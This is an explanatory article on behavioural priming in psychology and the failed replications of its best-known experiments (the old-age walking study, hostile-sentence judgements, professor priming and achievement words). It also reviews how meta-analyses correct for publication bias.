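# Priming effects and decision-making: what the failed replications mean for theories of judgement

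## What is priming, and which kind is in dispute?

Priming is a change in how a person responds to something because of a word, picture or object they encountered shortly before. Psychologists use the term for several effects, some of which have much stronger evidence than others. People who have just read "doctor" recognise "nurse" as an English word slightly faster than people who have just read an unrelated word. According to a famous experiment, people who have just read words about old age walk more slowly down the corridor when they leave. Pashler, Coburn and Harris (2012) pointed out in *Priming of Social Distance?* that hundreds of laboratories had directly repeated results of the "doctor" kind. Few had tried to repeat results like the slow walking, and some of those few had found no effect.

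*Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996) reported the walking experiment, and *Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) failed to reproduce its result using automatic timing and a larger sample. By then the result had appeared in best-selling books and in accounts of how people decide. Many of those accounts concern bounded rationality, which is decision-making by agents with limited information, time and computing capacity. Such agents cannot weigh everything, so a theory of their decisions has to state which features of a situation will influence them. The priming experiments seemed to show that almost any feature could.

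### Semantic priming

The "doctor" effect is semantic priming, the faster or more accurate recognition of a word after a related word. The classic demonstration is Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*. Twelve high-school students looked at two strings of letters, one above the other, and pressed a "yes" key if both were real words and a "no" key if not. Some word pairs were related (bread and butter, nurse and doctor). Others recombined the same words (bread and doctor, nurse and butter) so that neither set had easier words. The students took 855 milliseconds on average for related pairs and 940 for unrelated ones, and 11 of the 12 showed a gap of more than 30 milliseconds. Both words appeared at once, so strictly speaking neither was a prime, but later experiments that showed one word and then the other found the same advantage.

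The usual explanation is spreading activation. On this account, memory is a network in which each concept is a node linked to related concepts, with stronger links between closer ones. Reading "nurse" activates its node, and some of the activation passes along the links. In the example from *On the other side of the mirror* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2014), a good deal reaches "doctor" and less reaches "uniform". Koriat (1981) describes the activation as falling off gradually with distance from the original concept. When "doctor" then appears on the screen, its node is already partway to the threshold for recognition and needs less input from the letters.

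Experiments that separate accuracy from bias show that a prime makes people more likely to read an unclear word as something related to the prime, without helping them see the word more clearly. Pashler and colleagues note that this bias is sensible, because related things tend to occur together.

An effect of less than a tenth of a second is among the easier things in psychology to measure, because one person can give many responses in a single session. If a person's individual response times have a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds, the average of 80 responses has a standard deviation of only about 22 milliseconds (200 divided by the square root of 80). Each person also sees both related and unrelated pairs, so a person's general slowness affects both conditions and cancels out when they are compared.

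In *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, Sherman and Rivers (2021) reanalysed ordinary data from the word-recognition task, in which every participant had responded to every kind of pair. When they used only each participant's first response, the normally robust priming effect was no longer statistically significant. They estimated that detecting the effect reliably takes 17 participants with the usual design and 602 if each participant gives only one response.

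Masked response priming is a different effect, but equally solid. A participant learns to press the left key for a diamond and the right key for a square. Another diamond or square, the prime, flashes up less than a tenth of a second before each target shape. Responses are faster when the prime matches the target, and slower and more often wrong when it conflicts. The difference can reach 100 milliseconds in responses that take only about 400. The target can also mask the prime so that people cannot tell which shape it was, and under suitable conditions the effect is just as large. So a stimulus that nobody consciously sees can influence an action. But this influence is much narrower than a change in how somebody walks, spends or votes, because the action is one of two key presses that the instructions have already set up, and it follows within a fraction of a second.

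### The proposed route from a word to an action

Behavioural priming is a claimed change in later judgement or action caused by a prime unrelated to the task. Its proposed mechanism starts from the same network. Bargh and colleagues added the idea that the mind also stores representations of behaviour, and that these can become active in the same way as concepts and attitudes.

In the old-age experiment, a participant unscrambles sentences that contain words such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". These words would activate the concept of old people, and the activation would spread to traits the participant associates with them, such as slowness. The concept of slowness would then make slow walking more accessible, meaning readier for use, so the participant would walk more slowly when leaving, without deciding to.

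The theory depends most on the last step, which psychologists call the perception-behaviour link. The idea has respectable precedents. William James held in 1890 that thinking of a movement makes the movement more likely, a principle known as ideomotor action. In 1951 Karl Lashley used the word "priming" for the way thought prepares the body to act, as when a speaker lines up words before saying them. Bargh and colleagues credit him with the first use of the word in this sense. Imitation also suggests a link, because to copy a gesture a person must somehow turn the sight of it into a movement, and several theorists had proposed that perceiving and acting share a single code.

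In the most suggestive earlier experiment, from 1983 by Charles Carver and colleagues, participants who had been shown hostile words gave longer electric shocks to a supposed learner, who was working with the experimenters. However, the experimenters had told participants to give shocks, so the words could at most have affected how long the shocks lasted. The 1996 experiments were designed to test whether a prime could also give someone the idea of an action.

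Bargh and Chartrand then generalised the claim in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being* (1999). They argued that the whole sequence from environment to perception to behaviour runs without conscious choice, and that processes of this sort determine most of everyday life. In one of their experiments, participants sat with two people in succession, both secretly working for the experimenters. One kept rubbing their face and the other kept shaking a foot. Participants made each gesture more often when they were with the person making it, and none reported noticing.

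That kind of mimicry requires few mental steps, because the action seen and the action performed are the same. Words about old age have to activate a stereotype, then a trait, then a manner of walking. Evidence for mimicry therefore gives the effect of old-age words some plausibility but little further support.

Sherman and Rivers do not accept that behavioural priming is a distinct category. They argue that pressing a key is behaviour too, and that nobody has given a principled rule for which behaviours count. They make the same complaint about "social priming", a common label for the same studies, since there is nothing especially social about walking speed. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *What Is "Social Priming"?*, agrees that "social" is a misnomer but thinks there is a real difference: a semantic prime readies one particular response, whereas the disputed primes supposedly alter a person's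 conduct more broadly. That seems to describe accurately what researchers claimed. But Sherman and Rivers make a good point about how the two literatures diverged. The disputed studies almost always gave each participant one prime and took one measurement, a design that would have needed 602 people to find even the "doctor" effect.

### Three claims in one

A result like the slow walking contains three separate claims, and support for one of them can easily pass for support for the rest.

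The weakest claim about priming, which nobody disputes, is that cues affect behaviour. A "wet floor" sign gives people a reason to slow down, and they do. A stronger claim is that irrelevant, or incidental, cues affect behaviour. These are features of the situation that give no reason for or against any of the options. For example, the word "wrinkle" in a language test is no reason to walk slowly. The strongest claim is that irrelevant cues affect behaviour without people's awareness.

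An irrelevant word can change someone's behaviour through conscious thought. In the walking study, for example, a participant might notice the theme of old age, guess what the experimenter hopes to see and deliberately walk slowly. In their 2014 review, Doyen and colleagues suggest testing such cases by asking whether the finding would still be interesting if people were aware of the thing in question. The walking result would still be interesting if participants were aware of the words, but not if they were aware of the connection between the words and their walking, because they might then have slowed down only to please the experimenter.

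"Without awareness" can mean that people don't see the prime, as when a word flashes up too briefly to read, or that they see it but don't notice its influence. The old-age words were visible, since participants had to read them to unscramble the sentences, and so were the primes in most studies of this kind. Unseen primes especially appealed to researchers because nobody can deliberately respond to a word they did not see, so any effect seemed guaranteed to be automatic.

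The two versions require different evidence, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. To show that a prime was unseen, a researcher has to establish that participants could not tell whether it was present. To show that an influence went unnoticed, the researcher has to find out what participants thought was affecting them.

### How the idea grew

The belief that people do not know what moves them was well established in social psychology before researchers tested whether priming could change how fast people walked. *Anatomy of a Train Wreck* (2024), by the historian of science Ruth Leys, is the first detailed history of priming research. It dates the research from the early 1980s and gives a central place to a slightly earlier paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). Until then, social psychologists had relied heavily on asking people why they acted as they did. Nisbett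 and Wilson argued that people can report the products of their thinking but have no access to the process.

Their best-known evidence came from a mock consumer survey. *‘I am certain psychology will see many more train wrecks’* (Sutton, 2024) describes the survey in an extract from the book, which appears alongside an interview with Leys. Passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, and favoured the rightmost pair by about four to one. None mentioned position, and nearly all denied, when asked, that it could have mattered.

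Two further developments led up to John Bargh's work. Robert Zajonc, who supervised Bargh's doctorate at the University of Michigan, argued in the early 1980s that emotional reactions arise automatically and independently of thought. Meanwhile, cognitive scientists replaced Freud's unconscious, a store of repressed wishes, with one consisting of unnoticed information processing, which John Kihlstrom named the "cognitive unconscious" in 1987. According to Leys, by 1989 Bargh was treating the role of intention in human action as a question for experiments, and he later committed himself to explaining even the conscious, "executive" functions by unintentional processes.

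In studies from the late 1970s onwards, participants worked through sentences with a hostile or a kindly theme and then read about a man named Donald. Those who had seen the hostile words judged him more hostile. Neuroskeptic points out that these studies primed judgements about somebody else. In 1996 Bargh and his colleagues used much the same task and reported that people's own behaviour changed. A large literature followed, which the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis estimated at between 200 and 400 papers, according to *Definitely maybe*, a commentary on unconscious processes.

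Leys objects on philosophical grounds that psychologists moved too quickly from "people are sometimes wrong about what caused their choice" to "people's reasons do not explain what they do". Critics of the stocking study had made a similar objection: the shoppers did have reasons for thinking one pair better, even if position had helped produce those reasons. This is a fair objection to the larger theory, but neither it nor the history shows whether old-age words slow people down. The history does help explain why so many psychologists found that result easy to believe.

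### The statistical terms

The effect size used most often in this dispute, d, is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation within groups. If unprimed students take 8 seconds on average to walk a corridor and primed students take 8.5, with a standard deviation of 1 second in each group, d is 0.5. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) gives values of 1.04 and 0.79 for the original walking study, from two samples of 30 people. If walking times follow a normal curve, a d of 1.04 means the average primed student was slower than about 85 per cent of the unprimed ones.

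Pashler and colleagues found it odd that behavioural priming effects were so much larger than semantic ones. They calculated a d of 0.06 for a careful semantic priming experiment in which 80 people each gave 80 responses per condition, while well-known behavioural effects typically fell between 0.5 and 1.0. Behavioural priming should be weaker, because it requires everything semantic priming does plus several further steps from word to action, each open to competing influences. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough, since it rests on a single semantic experiment, and Sherman and Rivers arrived at about 0.2 for the same kind of task. But 0.2 is only a fifth of the effect in the first walking sample. Either primes affect walking far more than word recognition, or the published figures were too high.

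Small samples make the second possibility plausible. By convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. Statistical power is the probability that a study gives a significant result if the effect has a stated size. With 15 people in each group, as in the walking study, power reaches the customary 80 per cent only if the true d is about 1.06. If the true d is 0.5, power is roughly 26 per cent, so about three in four such studies would miss the effect. Those that found it would overestimate its size, because with groups of 15 the observed d has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant.

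Publication bias makes matters worse, because significant results are more likely to be published. Suppose 100 laboratories test a cue that has no effect. About five will get a significant result by chance. If journals publish those five and only ten of the 95 failures, the cue will appear to work in a third of published studies.

Preregistration means publicly committing to a hypothesis and analysis before seeing the data. A researcher who measures five unrelated outcomes, none of which the prime affects, has a 23 per cent chance of at least one significant result. Naming a single outcome in advance reduces that chance to 5 per cent.

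A close replication follows the original method as exactly as possible. One experiment that Pashler and colleagues repeated had asked 84 people to plot two points on graph paper, either close together or far apart, and then rate how close they felt to their families. The replication used the same coordinates with 92 people, but a computer gave the instructions so that no experimenter could give participants hints. Much of the apparent support for behavioural priming had come from conceptual replications, which test the same general idea with a new prime and a new behaviour. When a conceptual replication fails, researchers can always blame the new materials rather than doubt the original finding.

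## What did the famous experiments report, and what happened when they were repeated?

The slow-walking experiment is the best known of five priming experiments that other researchers later repeated, usually with many more participants. In the other four, the primes supposedly changed how people judged a stranger, how well they did in a quiz, how many words they found in a puzzle and how willing they were to help.

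A replication estimates the size of an effect and gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. It rules out effects outside that range. It can therefore rule out an effect as large as the one that made the original study famous without ruling out a smaller one, but it cannot show that the effect is exactly zero.

### Old-age words and walking speed

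Bargh, Chen and Burrows ran the walking experiment twice, with 30 New York University undergraduates each time. Each student worked alone on the sentence task, which the experimenter called a test of language proficiency. The student had to make a four-word sentence from each of 30 sets of five words. Bargh and colleagues kept words about slowness out of the old-age version, so that if students did slow down, the idea of slowness would have to come from their own stereotype of old people.

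When each student had finished, the experimenter mentioned that the lift was down the hall. Someone who seemed to be waiting for a professor then timed the first 9.75 metres of the walk with a hidden stopwatch. In the first run, primed students took 8.28 seconds on average and the others took 7.30. In the second, the averages were 8.20 and 7.23. To check whether the words had slowed people by making them sad, Bargh and colleagues gave the test to another 33 students and asked about their mood. The primed students were, if anything, slightly more cheerful.

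Doyen and colleagues had two main worries about the walking times. A person with a stopwatch can start or stop it a little early, and half a second matters here. An experimenter who knows which students have read the old-age words may also treat them differently, perhaps by speaking or moving more slowly. So in Brussels they hid infrared sensors in a corridor, the same 9.75 metres apart, and tested 120 students, twice as many as the two original samples combined. Four student experimenters who knew nothing of the 1996 study gave out the sentences in envelopes that participants opened themselves.

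Primed students took 6.27 seconds and the others 6.39, so the primed students were slightly faster, the opposite of the predicted effect. The effect size was a d of about −0.07, with an interval from roughly −0.43 to 0.29. The upper end of that interval corresponds to a slowing of about half a second, half of what the New York studies had found. The experiment therefore rules out an effect of the original size among these students under these conditions, but a small effect remains possible, since a true d of 0.2 is well within the interval.

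### What the experimenters expected

Doyen and colleagues then asked whether experimenters could have produced the New York result without meaning to. They recruited ten students as experimenters for a second study. In a one-hour briefing, they told half of them that old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other half that the words would make people walk faster. To make the prediction convincing, they had an accomplice go first with each experimenter and behave as predicted. This time the experimenters knew which version of the sentences each participant had. They also timed the walk by stopwatch, because Doyen and colleagues had told them that the infrared sensors were unreliable, but the sensors were in fact recording all 50 participants.

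When experimenters expected primed participants to be slow, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for primed participants and 6.52 for unprimed ones, a significant difference. When experimenters expected them to be fast, the sensor times were 6.07 and 6.01 seconds respectively, which is no real difference. With stopwatches, however, the experimenters who expected speed recorded 5.80 seconds for primed participants and 6.43 for unprimed ones, as if the old-age words had made people faster. This apparent effect came entirely from errors in the stopwatch timing.

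Doyen and colleagues suggested that the prime works only when the experimenter's behaviour is consistent with it. If expectations alone explained the results, primed participants should have sped up for the experimenters who expected them to be faster, and they did not. Yet people often retell the study as proof that the experimenters' expectations, and not the words, slowed participants down.

The data may not support even that. Each set of expectations had only about 25 participants, roughly a dozen for each version of the sentences, which is fewer than in the New York studies. Based on the reported figures, the difference between a slowing of 0.43 seconds and one of 0.06 seconds is small enough to be due to chance. Oddly, the unprimed participants also walked half a second slower for the experimenters who expected the *primed* group to be slow, perhaps because those experimenters were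 slower with everybody. The study gives good evidence that experimenters' expectations distort stopwatch timings and some evidence that they affect how people walk, but it cannot show that either happened in New York.

### Bargh's reply

Bargh answered in March 2012 with a blog post called "Nothing in Their Heads", which he later took down. Replication Index sets out and assesses each of his objections.

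Bargh's best objection was to the claim by Doyen and colleagues that the 1996 paper reported no precautions to keep the experimenter from knowing each student's group. In fact, Bargh and colleagues had written that the experimenter packed the tests in advance and picked a packet at random when a student arrived. He also left the room while the student worked, whereas the Brussels experimenters stayed. He may still have learned the student's group, because he came back in when the student had finished, and Doyen and colleagues found that a glance at the sheet was enough to identify it. The objection still weakens their suggestion about how the original result arose, but it doesn't explain why they found no slowing with 120 students and an accurate timer.

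Bargh suggested that several differences in procedure could explain the failure to replicate. He said that the Brussels experimenters had told participants to go straight down the hall, which would have drawn their attention to walking and so disrupted an automatic effect. But Doyen and colleagues wrote only that they had clearly directed participants to the end of the corridor, and the New York experimenter had likewise pointed students down the hall to the lift.

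Bargh also objected that the Brussels test had an old-age word in all 30 items, which he said made the theme obvious enough to cancel an unconscious influence. But the 1996 paper lists 28 such words for its own 30 items, and a difference of two words can hardly explain why a one-second effect disappeared.

The cultural objection is harder to dismiss. Priming can activate only associations that people already have, and Belgian students might not connect old age with slowness. Doyen and colleagues had asked 80 people for adjectives that describe old age and used the most frequent answers to replace words that did not carry over into French. Their sentences therefore probably suggested old age, but this does not show that the students associated old age with slowness. Bargh and colleagues never measured that association in their own students either, so neither study showed that its participants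 made the link the effect may depend on.

Finally, Bargh argued that dozens if not hundreds of conceptual replications supported the general phenomenon, so a single failure should not count for much. That would be a strong argument if researchers had published their failures as readily as their successes. The record for the walking experiment was also already mixed. According to Replication Index, Dijksterhuis and colleagues compared old-age words with neutral ones in two studies in 1998 and found d values of 0.25 and 0.29, neither significant. Later comparisons gave 0.23 in 2006 and −0.05 in 2008, before a clear success with 0.70 in 2011. The researchers who got weak results mostly presented them as evidence that the effect depended on some further condition, so few readers counted them as failures.

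Axel Cleeremans, one of the Brussels team, told a journalist that the group had run a further replication designed to meet Bargh's objections and had again found no effect. Pashler and colleagues had posted another failed replication online in 2011. Bargh declined to run the experiment again, saying, "I don't think anyone would believe me."

### Hostile sentences and the judgement of Donald

Srull and Wyer (1979) ran the Donald experiment, from which Bargh took his sentence task. Their claim was more modest than Bargh's because it needed fewer steps. A hostile word only had to make hostility come to mind when the participant next read about an ambiguous person. If priming fails to do even this, it is harder to see how it could change the participant's own behaviour.

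Participants picked three words out of four to make a sentence. "Hand break his nose", for example, yields "break his nose" or "break his hand". For some participants 80 per cent of the sentences described hostile acts, and for others 20 per cent did. All the participants then went to a second researcher, supposedly for a different study, and read about a day in the life of a man called Donald, in which, for example, he insisted that a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty. They rated Donald on traits such as "hostile" and "kind", from 0 to 10, and then rated how hostile some separate acts were.

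Srull and Wyer tested 96 people but also varied the number of sentences, the delay before the ratings and the version of the story, which left four people in each combination. In the groups that matter most here, which made 30 sentences and gave their ratings immediately, Donald's average hostility rating was 8.57 after mostly hostile sentences and 5.56 after mostly neutral ones. Ratings of ambiguous acts also differed by about three points.

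A three-point shift on such a scale is enormous and may reflect an error in the published statistics. McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) note in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)* that Wyer himself acknowledged this possibility. In a similar study that he and Srull published a year later, the standard deviations were about six times as large. The original data no longer exist, so nobody can calculate a trustworthy d.

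A registered replication report is a project in which many laboratories follow one protocol, fix the analysis in advance and publish whatever they find. McCarthy and colleagues organised 26 laboratories, and the 22 that reached the required sample size had 5,610 participants between them. With advice from Wyer, they wrote new sentences because the old ones had been lost, and renamed the man Ronald in case "Donald" made people think of Donald Trump.

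Participants who had made mostly hostile sentences rated Ronald 0.08 points more hostile (interval 0.004 to 0.16) but the ambiguous acts 0.08 points less hostile (interval −0.18 to 0.01). The first result is just significant in the predicted direction, but it is weak evidence for the theory because it amounts to a d of only about 0.06 and the companion measure shifted equally far in the opposite direction. McCarthy and colleagues calculate that a study would need 4,362 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small.

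While they were planning the project, Wyer had cautioned that participants in a hurry to finish might read the sentences less attentively than those in 1979. The sentence task had originally come as a surprise, before the study that participants had signed up for, whereas in 2018 the sentences and ratings were part of one long booklet, often completed in a large classroom. The concern is reasonable, but Srull and Wyer had themselves reported the effect in 1980 with a two-hour packet of varied tasks.

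For this procedure, the replication rules out a shift of more than about a sixth of a point in how people judge the man. Hostile words might still bias judgement under quite different conditions. McCarthy and colleagues suggest trying designs in which each participant sees many primes and responds to each within moments, much like the experiments that established semantic priming.

### Professors, hooligans and quiz scores

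In 1998 Ap Dijksterhuis and Ad van Knippenberg reported that people answer more general-knowledge questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about football hooligans. Participants spent a few minutes listing the behaviour, lifestyle and appearance of a typical member of one group, and then took a supposedly unrelated multiple-choice quiz. In the fourth experiment they thought directly about intelligence or stupidity. Those who thought about intelligence scored 13 percentage points higher, or 2.6 more correct answers out of 20.

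This result is more surprising than the slow-walking result, because thinking about professors for five minutes can't teach anyone new facts. Dijksterhuis and van Knippenberg suggested that the prime made people try harder, use better strategies or trust their hunches more.

Shanks, Newell and colleagues (2013), in *Priming Intelligent Behavior*, planned to test whether people were unaware of this influence, but could not find the influence itself in nine experiments with 475 participants. The most informative experiment followed the original method closely with 50 people in each group, more than any published study had used. The 1998 groups had ranged from about 10 to 32 people. The professor group got 40.5 per cent of the questions right and the hooligan group 39.6 per cent, a d of 0.11. The four original experiments had reported values between 0.83 and 1.35. An experiment with 50 people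 in each group would almost certainly have detected a d of 0.8, but could easily have missed one of 0.2.

The other experiments tested possible reasons for the failure. Shanks and colleagues added an eight-minute film about professors or hooligans in case the prime had been too weak. They also tried reasoning puzzles instead of a quiz, in case knowledge was too fixed to change. Neither change produced the effect. To test whether participants in earlier studies had guessed the hypothesis and played along, they told one set of participants exactly how the prime should affect their scores. The difference was still slightly in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

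There is some evidence, though not decisive, that scores on such a quiz can be raised. When Shanks and colleagues paid some participants 20 pence for each correct answer, their average rose from 38.6 to 44.5 per cent, but this effect was only just significant, on a one-sided test. In the same experiment, the professor group scored 4.3 points higher than the hooligan group, a difference that could easily have been chance with 20 people in each group.

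To combine the nine experiments, Shanks and colleagues used a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are if there is no effect with how probable they are if there is one, given an assumed spread of possible effect sizes. The result was 12.1 in favour of no effect. This is strong evidence, but a reader who had begun by thinking the effect ten times more likely to be real than not should end up thinking it only slightly more likely to be absent. Shanks and colleagues also counted the published attempts that used the basic procedure. Seven experiments, from three research groups, had found the effect, and six, including three of their own, had not.

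Dijksterhuis replied that details of the procedure, such as testing people in groups rather than alone, might explain the failures. He volunteered when sceptics asked for researchers willing to submit their own findings to a large replication. He and his colleagues had rerun the study twice to check the procedure, and found overall differences of only 2 to 3 points. Among men, however, the differences were 9.3 and 7.6 points, while among women they were close to zero. The new protocol therefore required every laboratory to recruit enough men and women to test whether the effect differed between them.

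Forty laboratories in 19 countries took part in the replication described in *Registered Replication Report* (O'Donnell, Nelson and colleagues, 2018). The main analysis used the 23 laboratories that met every requirement, with 4,493 participants. Students wrote for five minutes about life as a professor or a hooligan and then answered 30 questions. A computer assigned them to groups, so the experimenters could not know who had received which prime.

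The professor group scored 0.14 percentage points higher, about a twenty-fifth of one question, with an interval from −0.71 to 1.00. That interval excludes both the original 13-point difference and the 2 to 3 points that Dijksterhuis and his colleagues had found when they checked the procedure. The difference was 0.01 points among men and 0.02 among women. With all 40 laboratories included, the overall difference was −0.02 points. Two of the 23 laboratories found a significant effect, and in both the hooligan group did better.

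After the quiz, 62.7 per cent of participants said that there could be a link between the writing and the questions. When O'Donnell and colleagues left those people out, the professor group led by 2.07 points, with an interval from 0.57 to 3.57. A defender of priming could therefore argue that it works on people who don't suspect a link.

This comparison has a problem, though. The computer had put almost equal numbers in each group, 2,252 and 2,241, but after the exclusions 718 people remained in the professor group and 959 in the hooligan group. People who had written about professors were evidently more likely to see a link, so those left in the two groups may have differed in ways other than the prime. Random assignment protects against such differences, and removing people for what they said after the quiz gives up that protection. The effect also shrank to 1.24 points, and was no longer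 significant, when O'Donnell and colleagues included all 40 laboratories. The result might justify a new experiment designed to keep people from suspecting a link, but it is weak evidence that the effect exists.

### Achievement words and word puzzles

Bargh, Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues argued in *The Automated Will* (2001) that words can activate a goal as well as a stereotype. Their 78 participants first solved a word-search puzzle. The primed group's word list included seven words about achievement, such as "win", "strive" and "succeed". The other group's list had words such as "carpet" and "shampoo" in their place. Everyone then looked for as many foods, insects and colours as they could find in three more puzzles, and the primed group found significantly more.

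Another experiment seemed to confirm that the words had triggered a goal. An activated concept should fade with time, but an unmet goal should grow stronger until the person can act on it. Bargh and his colleagues put a five-minute task between the priming puzzle and the test, and the effect more than doubled.

Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, repeated both experiments. Participants drew a folded puzzle from a box so that the experimenter never saw which version they had. In the first replication, with 98 people, the primed group found 17.8 words on average and the other group found 19.4. Accounting for gender, Harris and colleagues put d at −0.24, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.15. In the second, 66 people drew their family tree for five minutes before the test, as in the original. The two groups averaged 19.28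 and 19.29, and the interval for d ran from −0.52 to 0.45.

Harris and colleagues estimate that the first experiment of 2001 had a d of 0.70. The intervals from both of their replications exclude that value, and the delayed effect should have been even larger. The immediate replication is compatible with at most a very small benefit, while the delayed one is compatible with a moderate benefit. Harris and colleagues point out that if the true d were 0.2, each of their experiments would have had less than a 20 per cent chance of detecting it. The same is true of the original experiment.

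Bargh, who reviewed the replication before publication, suggested that the experimenter's absence from the room might have mattered. Harris and colleagues replied that other researchers had reported similar effects from online experiments, with no experimenter present. Those reports show that researchers did not consider the experimenter's presence essential, but it could still have made a difference in this task.

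Harris and colleagues also found a possible flaw in the original design. Bargh and his colleagues seem to have used only one priming puzzle for each group. If the achievement puzzle contained more diagonal words, for example, and the test puzzles did too, the primed group would have had better practice, whatever the words meant. Harris and colleagues made five versions of each puzzle to avoid this. They could not check whether the 2001 study had this problem, because Bargh, who responded helpfully to their request, no longer had the materials. He acknowledged that one published graph contained wrong numbers, but said that the errors had not affected the analysis.

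### Money and helpfulness

Kathleen Vohs, Nicole Mead and Miranda Goode reported in *The Psychological Consequences of Money* (2006) that reminders of money make people more self-reliant and less helpful. Participants who had unscrambled phrases about money worked longer on a difficult problem before asking for help. They also spent less time helping others.

In 2015, Doug Rohrer, Pashler and Harris published a well-known set of failed replications of money-priming experiments from a 2013 paper by Eugene Caruso, Vohs and colleagues. The 2013 paper had reported that reminders of money made people more favourable to free markets and more accepting of inequality. With larger samples, Rohrer and his colleagues found no such change. Their results count against the broad claim that a passing reminder of money alters people's outlook. The experiments did not directly test the claim about helping,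 since a prime could in principle affect how people treat a stranger without affecting their politics.

### Original and repeated results

The table compares the four cases in which researchers repeated the original task. Positive numbers are differences in the predicted direction, and brackets give 95 per cent intervals.

| Prime and outcome | Original sample | Original effect | Replication | Replication sample | Replication effect |
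|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old-age words, walking time | 30 and 30 | d = 1.04 and 0.79 | Doyen and colleagues, first experiment | 120 | d ≈ −0.07 (−0.43 to 0.29) |
| Hostile sentences, judgement of Donald | 96, with 8 in each group compared | about 3 points on a 0–10 scale | McCarthy and colleagues | 5,610 | 0.08 points (0.004 to 0.16); d ≈ 0.06 |
| Hostile sentences, judgement of ambiguous acts | the same people | about 3 points | McCarthy and colleagues | 5,610 | −0.08 points (−0.18 to 0.01) |
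| Professor or hooligan, quiz score | groups of about 10 to 32 | d = 0.83 to 1.35 | Shanks and colleagues, largest experiment | 100 | d = 0.11 (about −0.28 to 0.50) |
| Professor or hooligan, quiz score | as above | 13 percentage points in the fourth experiment | O'Donnell and colleagues | 4,493 | 0.14 percentage points (−0.71 to 1.00) |
| Achievement words, puzzle straight afterwards | 78 | d ≈ 0.70 | Harris and colleagues, first experiment | 98 | d = −0.24 (−0.64 to 0.15) |
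| Achievement words, puzzle after five minutes | a separate experiment | more than double the immediate effect | Harris and colleagues, second experiment | 66 | d = −0.03 (−0.52 to 0.45) |

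## Do the studies taken together show an effect that depends on conditions?

The failed replications covered a few of the hundreds of published priming studies. Defenders of behavioural priming argue that the literature as a whole shows a real effect, and that the replications failed because they did not recreate the conditions it depends on.

Two large syntheses appear at first to contradict each other. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found an average d of 0.37 across 862 effects from 351 studies. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, gathered 70 close replications. The average effect was 0.40 in the 18 replications whose teams included an original author and 0.002 in the 52 by independent teams. None of those 52 found a significant effect in the original direction.

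### Two ways of adding up the evidence

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To cover as much of the field as possible in theirs, Dai and colleagues looked for published and unpublished experiments that randomly assigned people to a prime or a neutral alternative and then measured their behaviour. The primes included the word "win" and pictures of banknotes, and the behaviours included solving anagrams, eating, spending and giving to charity. The experiments dated from 1983 to 2020, and 77 per cent of the effects came from published reports.

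*From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) averaged 352 effects of word primes and found a d of about 0.35. Dai and colleagues reused nearly all of those reports and added 149 more, so the close agreement between the two averages is not independent confirmation.

Mac Giolla and colleagues were much more selective, accepting only close replications whose authors named the experiment they were repeating. The 70 replications covered 49 original findings and had 30,372 participants, compared with 3,087 in the original studies. The original effect sizes averaged 0.72, and in 66 of the 70 replications the effect was smaller than in the original study.

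The first average summarizes the effects reported across all kinds of priming experiments, and the second summarizes the results of attempts to replicate a particular effect. Both can be calculated correctly, but if the reported effects are too large, averaging more of them will not correct the overestimate.

### Correcting for missing failures

Publication bias leaves a pattern in a literature, because the small studies that reach print tend to report larger effects than the big ones. One correction, called PET, uses this pattern. It fits a straight line to the reported effects:

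effect = a + b × standard error

The standard error measures a study's imprecision and shrinks as the sample grows. The number a is the line's value at a standard error of zero, so it estimates the result of an enormous study.

For Dai and colleagues' data, a was 0.15 and b was 0.99. A study with 20 people in each group has a standard error of about 0.32, so the line predicts a reported d of about 0.47. With 200 people in each group, the prediction falls to about 0.25. A related method, PEESE, uses the square of the standard error instead. This produces a curve that flattens among the larger studies and usually gives a higher estimate.

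Other methods model the selection directly. For example, an analyst assumes that journals are much less likely to publish non-significant results, then works out which true average effect would produce the published results. The table gives Dai and colleagues' main estimates.

| Method | Estimated d | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.37 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| PET | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.28 |
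| PEESE | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Severe selection for significant results in either direction | 0.27 | not given |
| Severe selection for significant results in the predicted direction | 0.03 | not given |
| Significant results 10,000 times likelier to appear | 0.14 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Preregistered effects only | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.24 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that priming is robust to bias, and emphasise the higher estimates. They follow a common rule of reporting PEESE whenever PET is significantly above zero. Replication Index's *Priming MAY Work (Dai …. Albarracin, 2023, Psych Bull)* (2026) objects that PET only just passed that test, and would have failed at a stricter 1 per cent threshold. That is correct, but the estimate would then have been 0.15, not close to zero as the blog says.

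The choice between 0.27 and 0.03 matters more. Dai and colleagues prefer 0.27 because their data include both positive and negative effects, which suggests to them that journals accept significant results in either direction. But a journal that strongly preferred successful primes would still publish some negative results. The analyst also assumes the severity of selection in these models, so 0.03 is a pessimistic scenario, not a measurement.

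The estimate of 0.14 is the best evidence in the table for a real average effect. It remains positive even if we assume that almost no non-significant results are published. However, the method corrects for unpublished results, not for results that researchers made stronger by trying several analyses, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may not report doing this.

Researchers have not agreed on how to choose among these methods. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* (Shanks and Vadillo, 2021) describes simulations in which Evan Carter and colleagues created over 400 kinds of artificial literature, each with a known true effect. Every method failed badly in some of them. The paper also describes how Amanda Kvarven and colleagues compared meta-analyses with large preregistered replications of the same effects. Every meta-analysis had overestimated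 the effect, and bias correction reduced the error. This is a good reason to expect the true average to be below 0.37, but it cannot show how far below.

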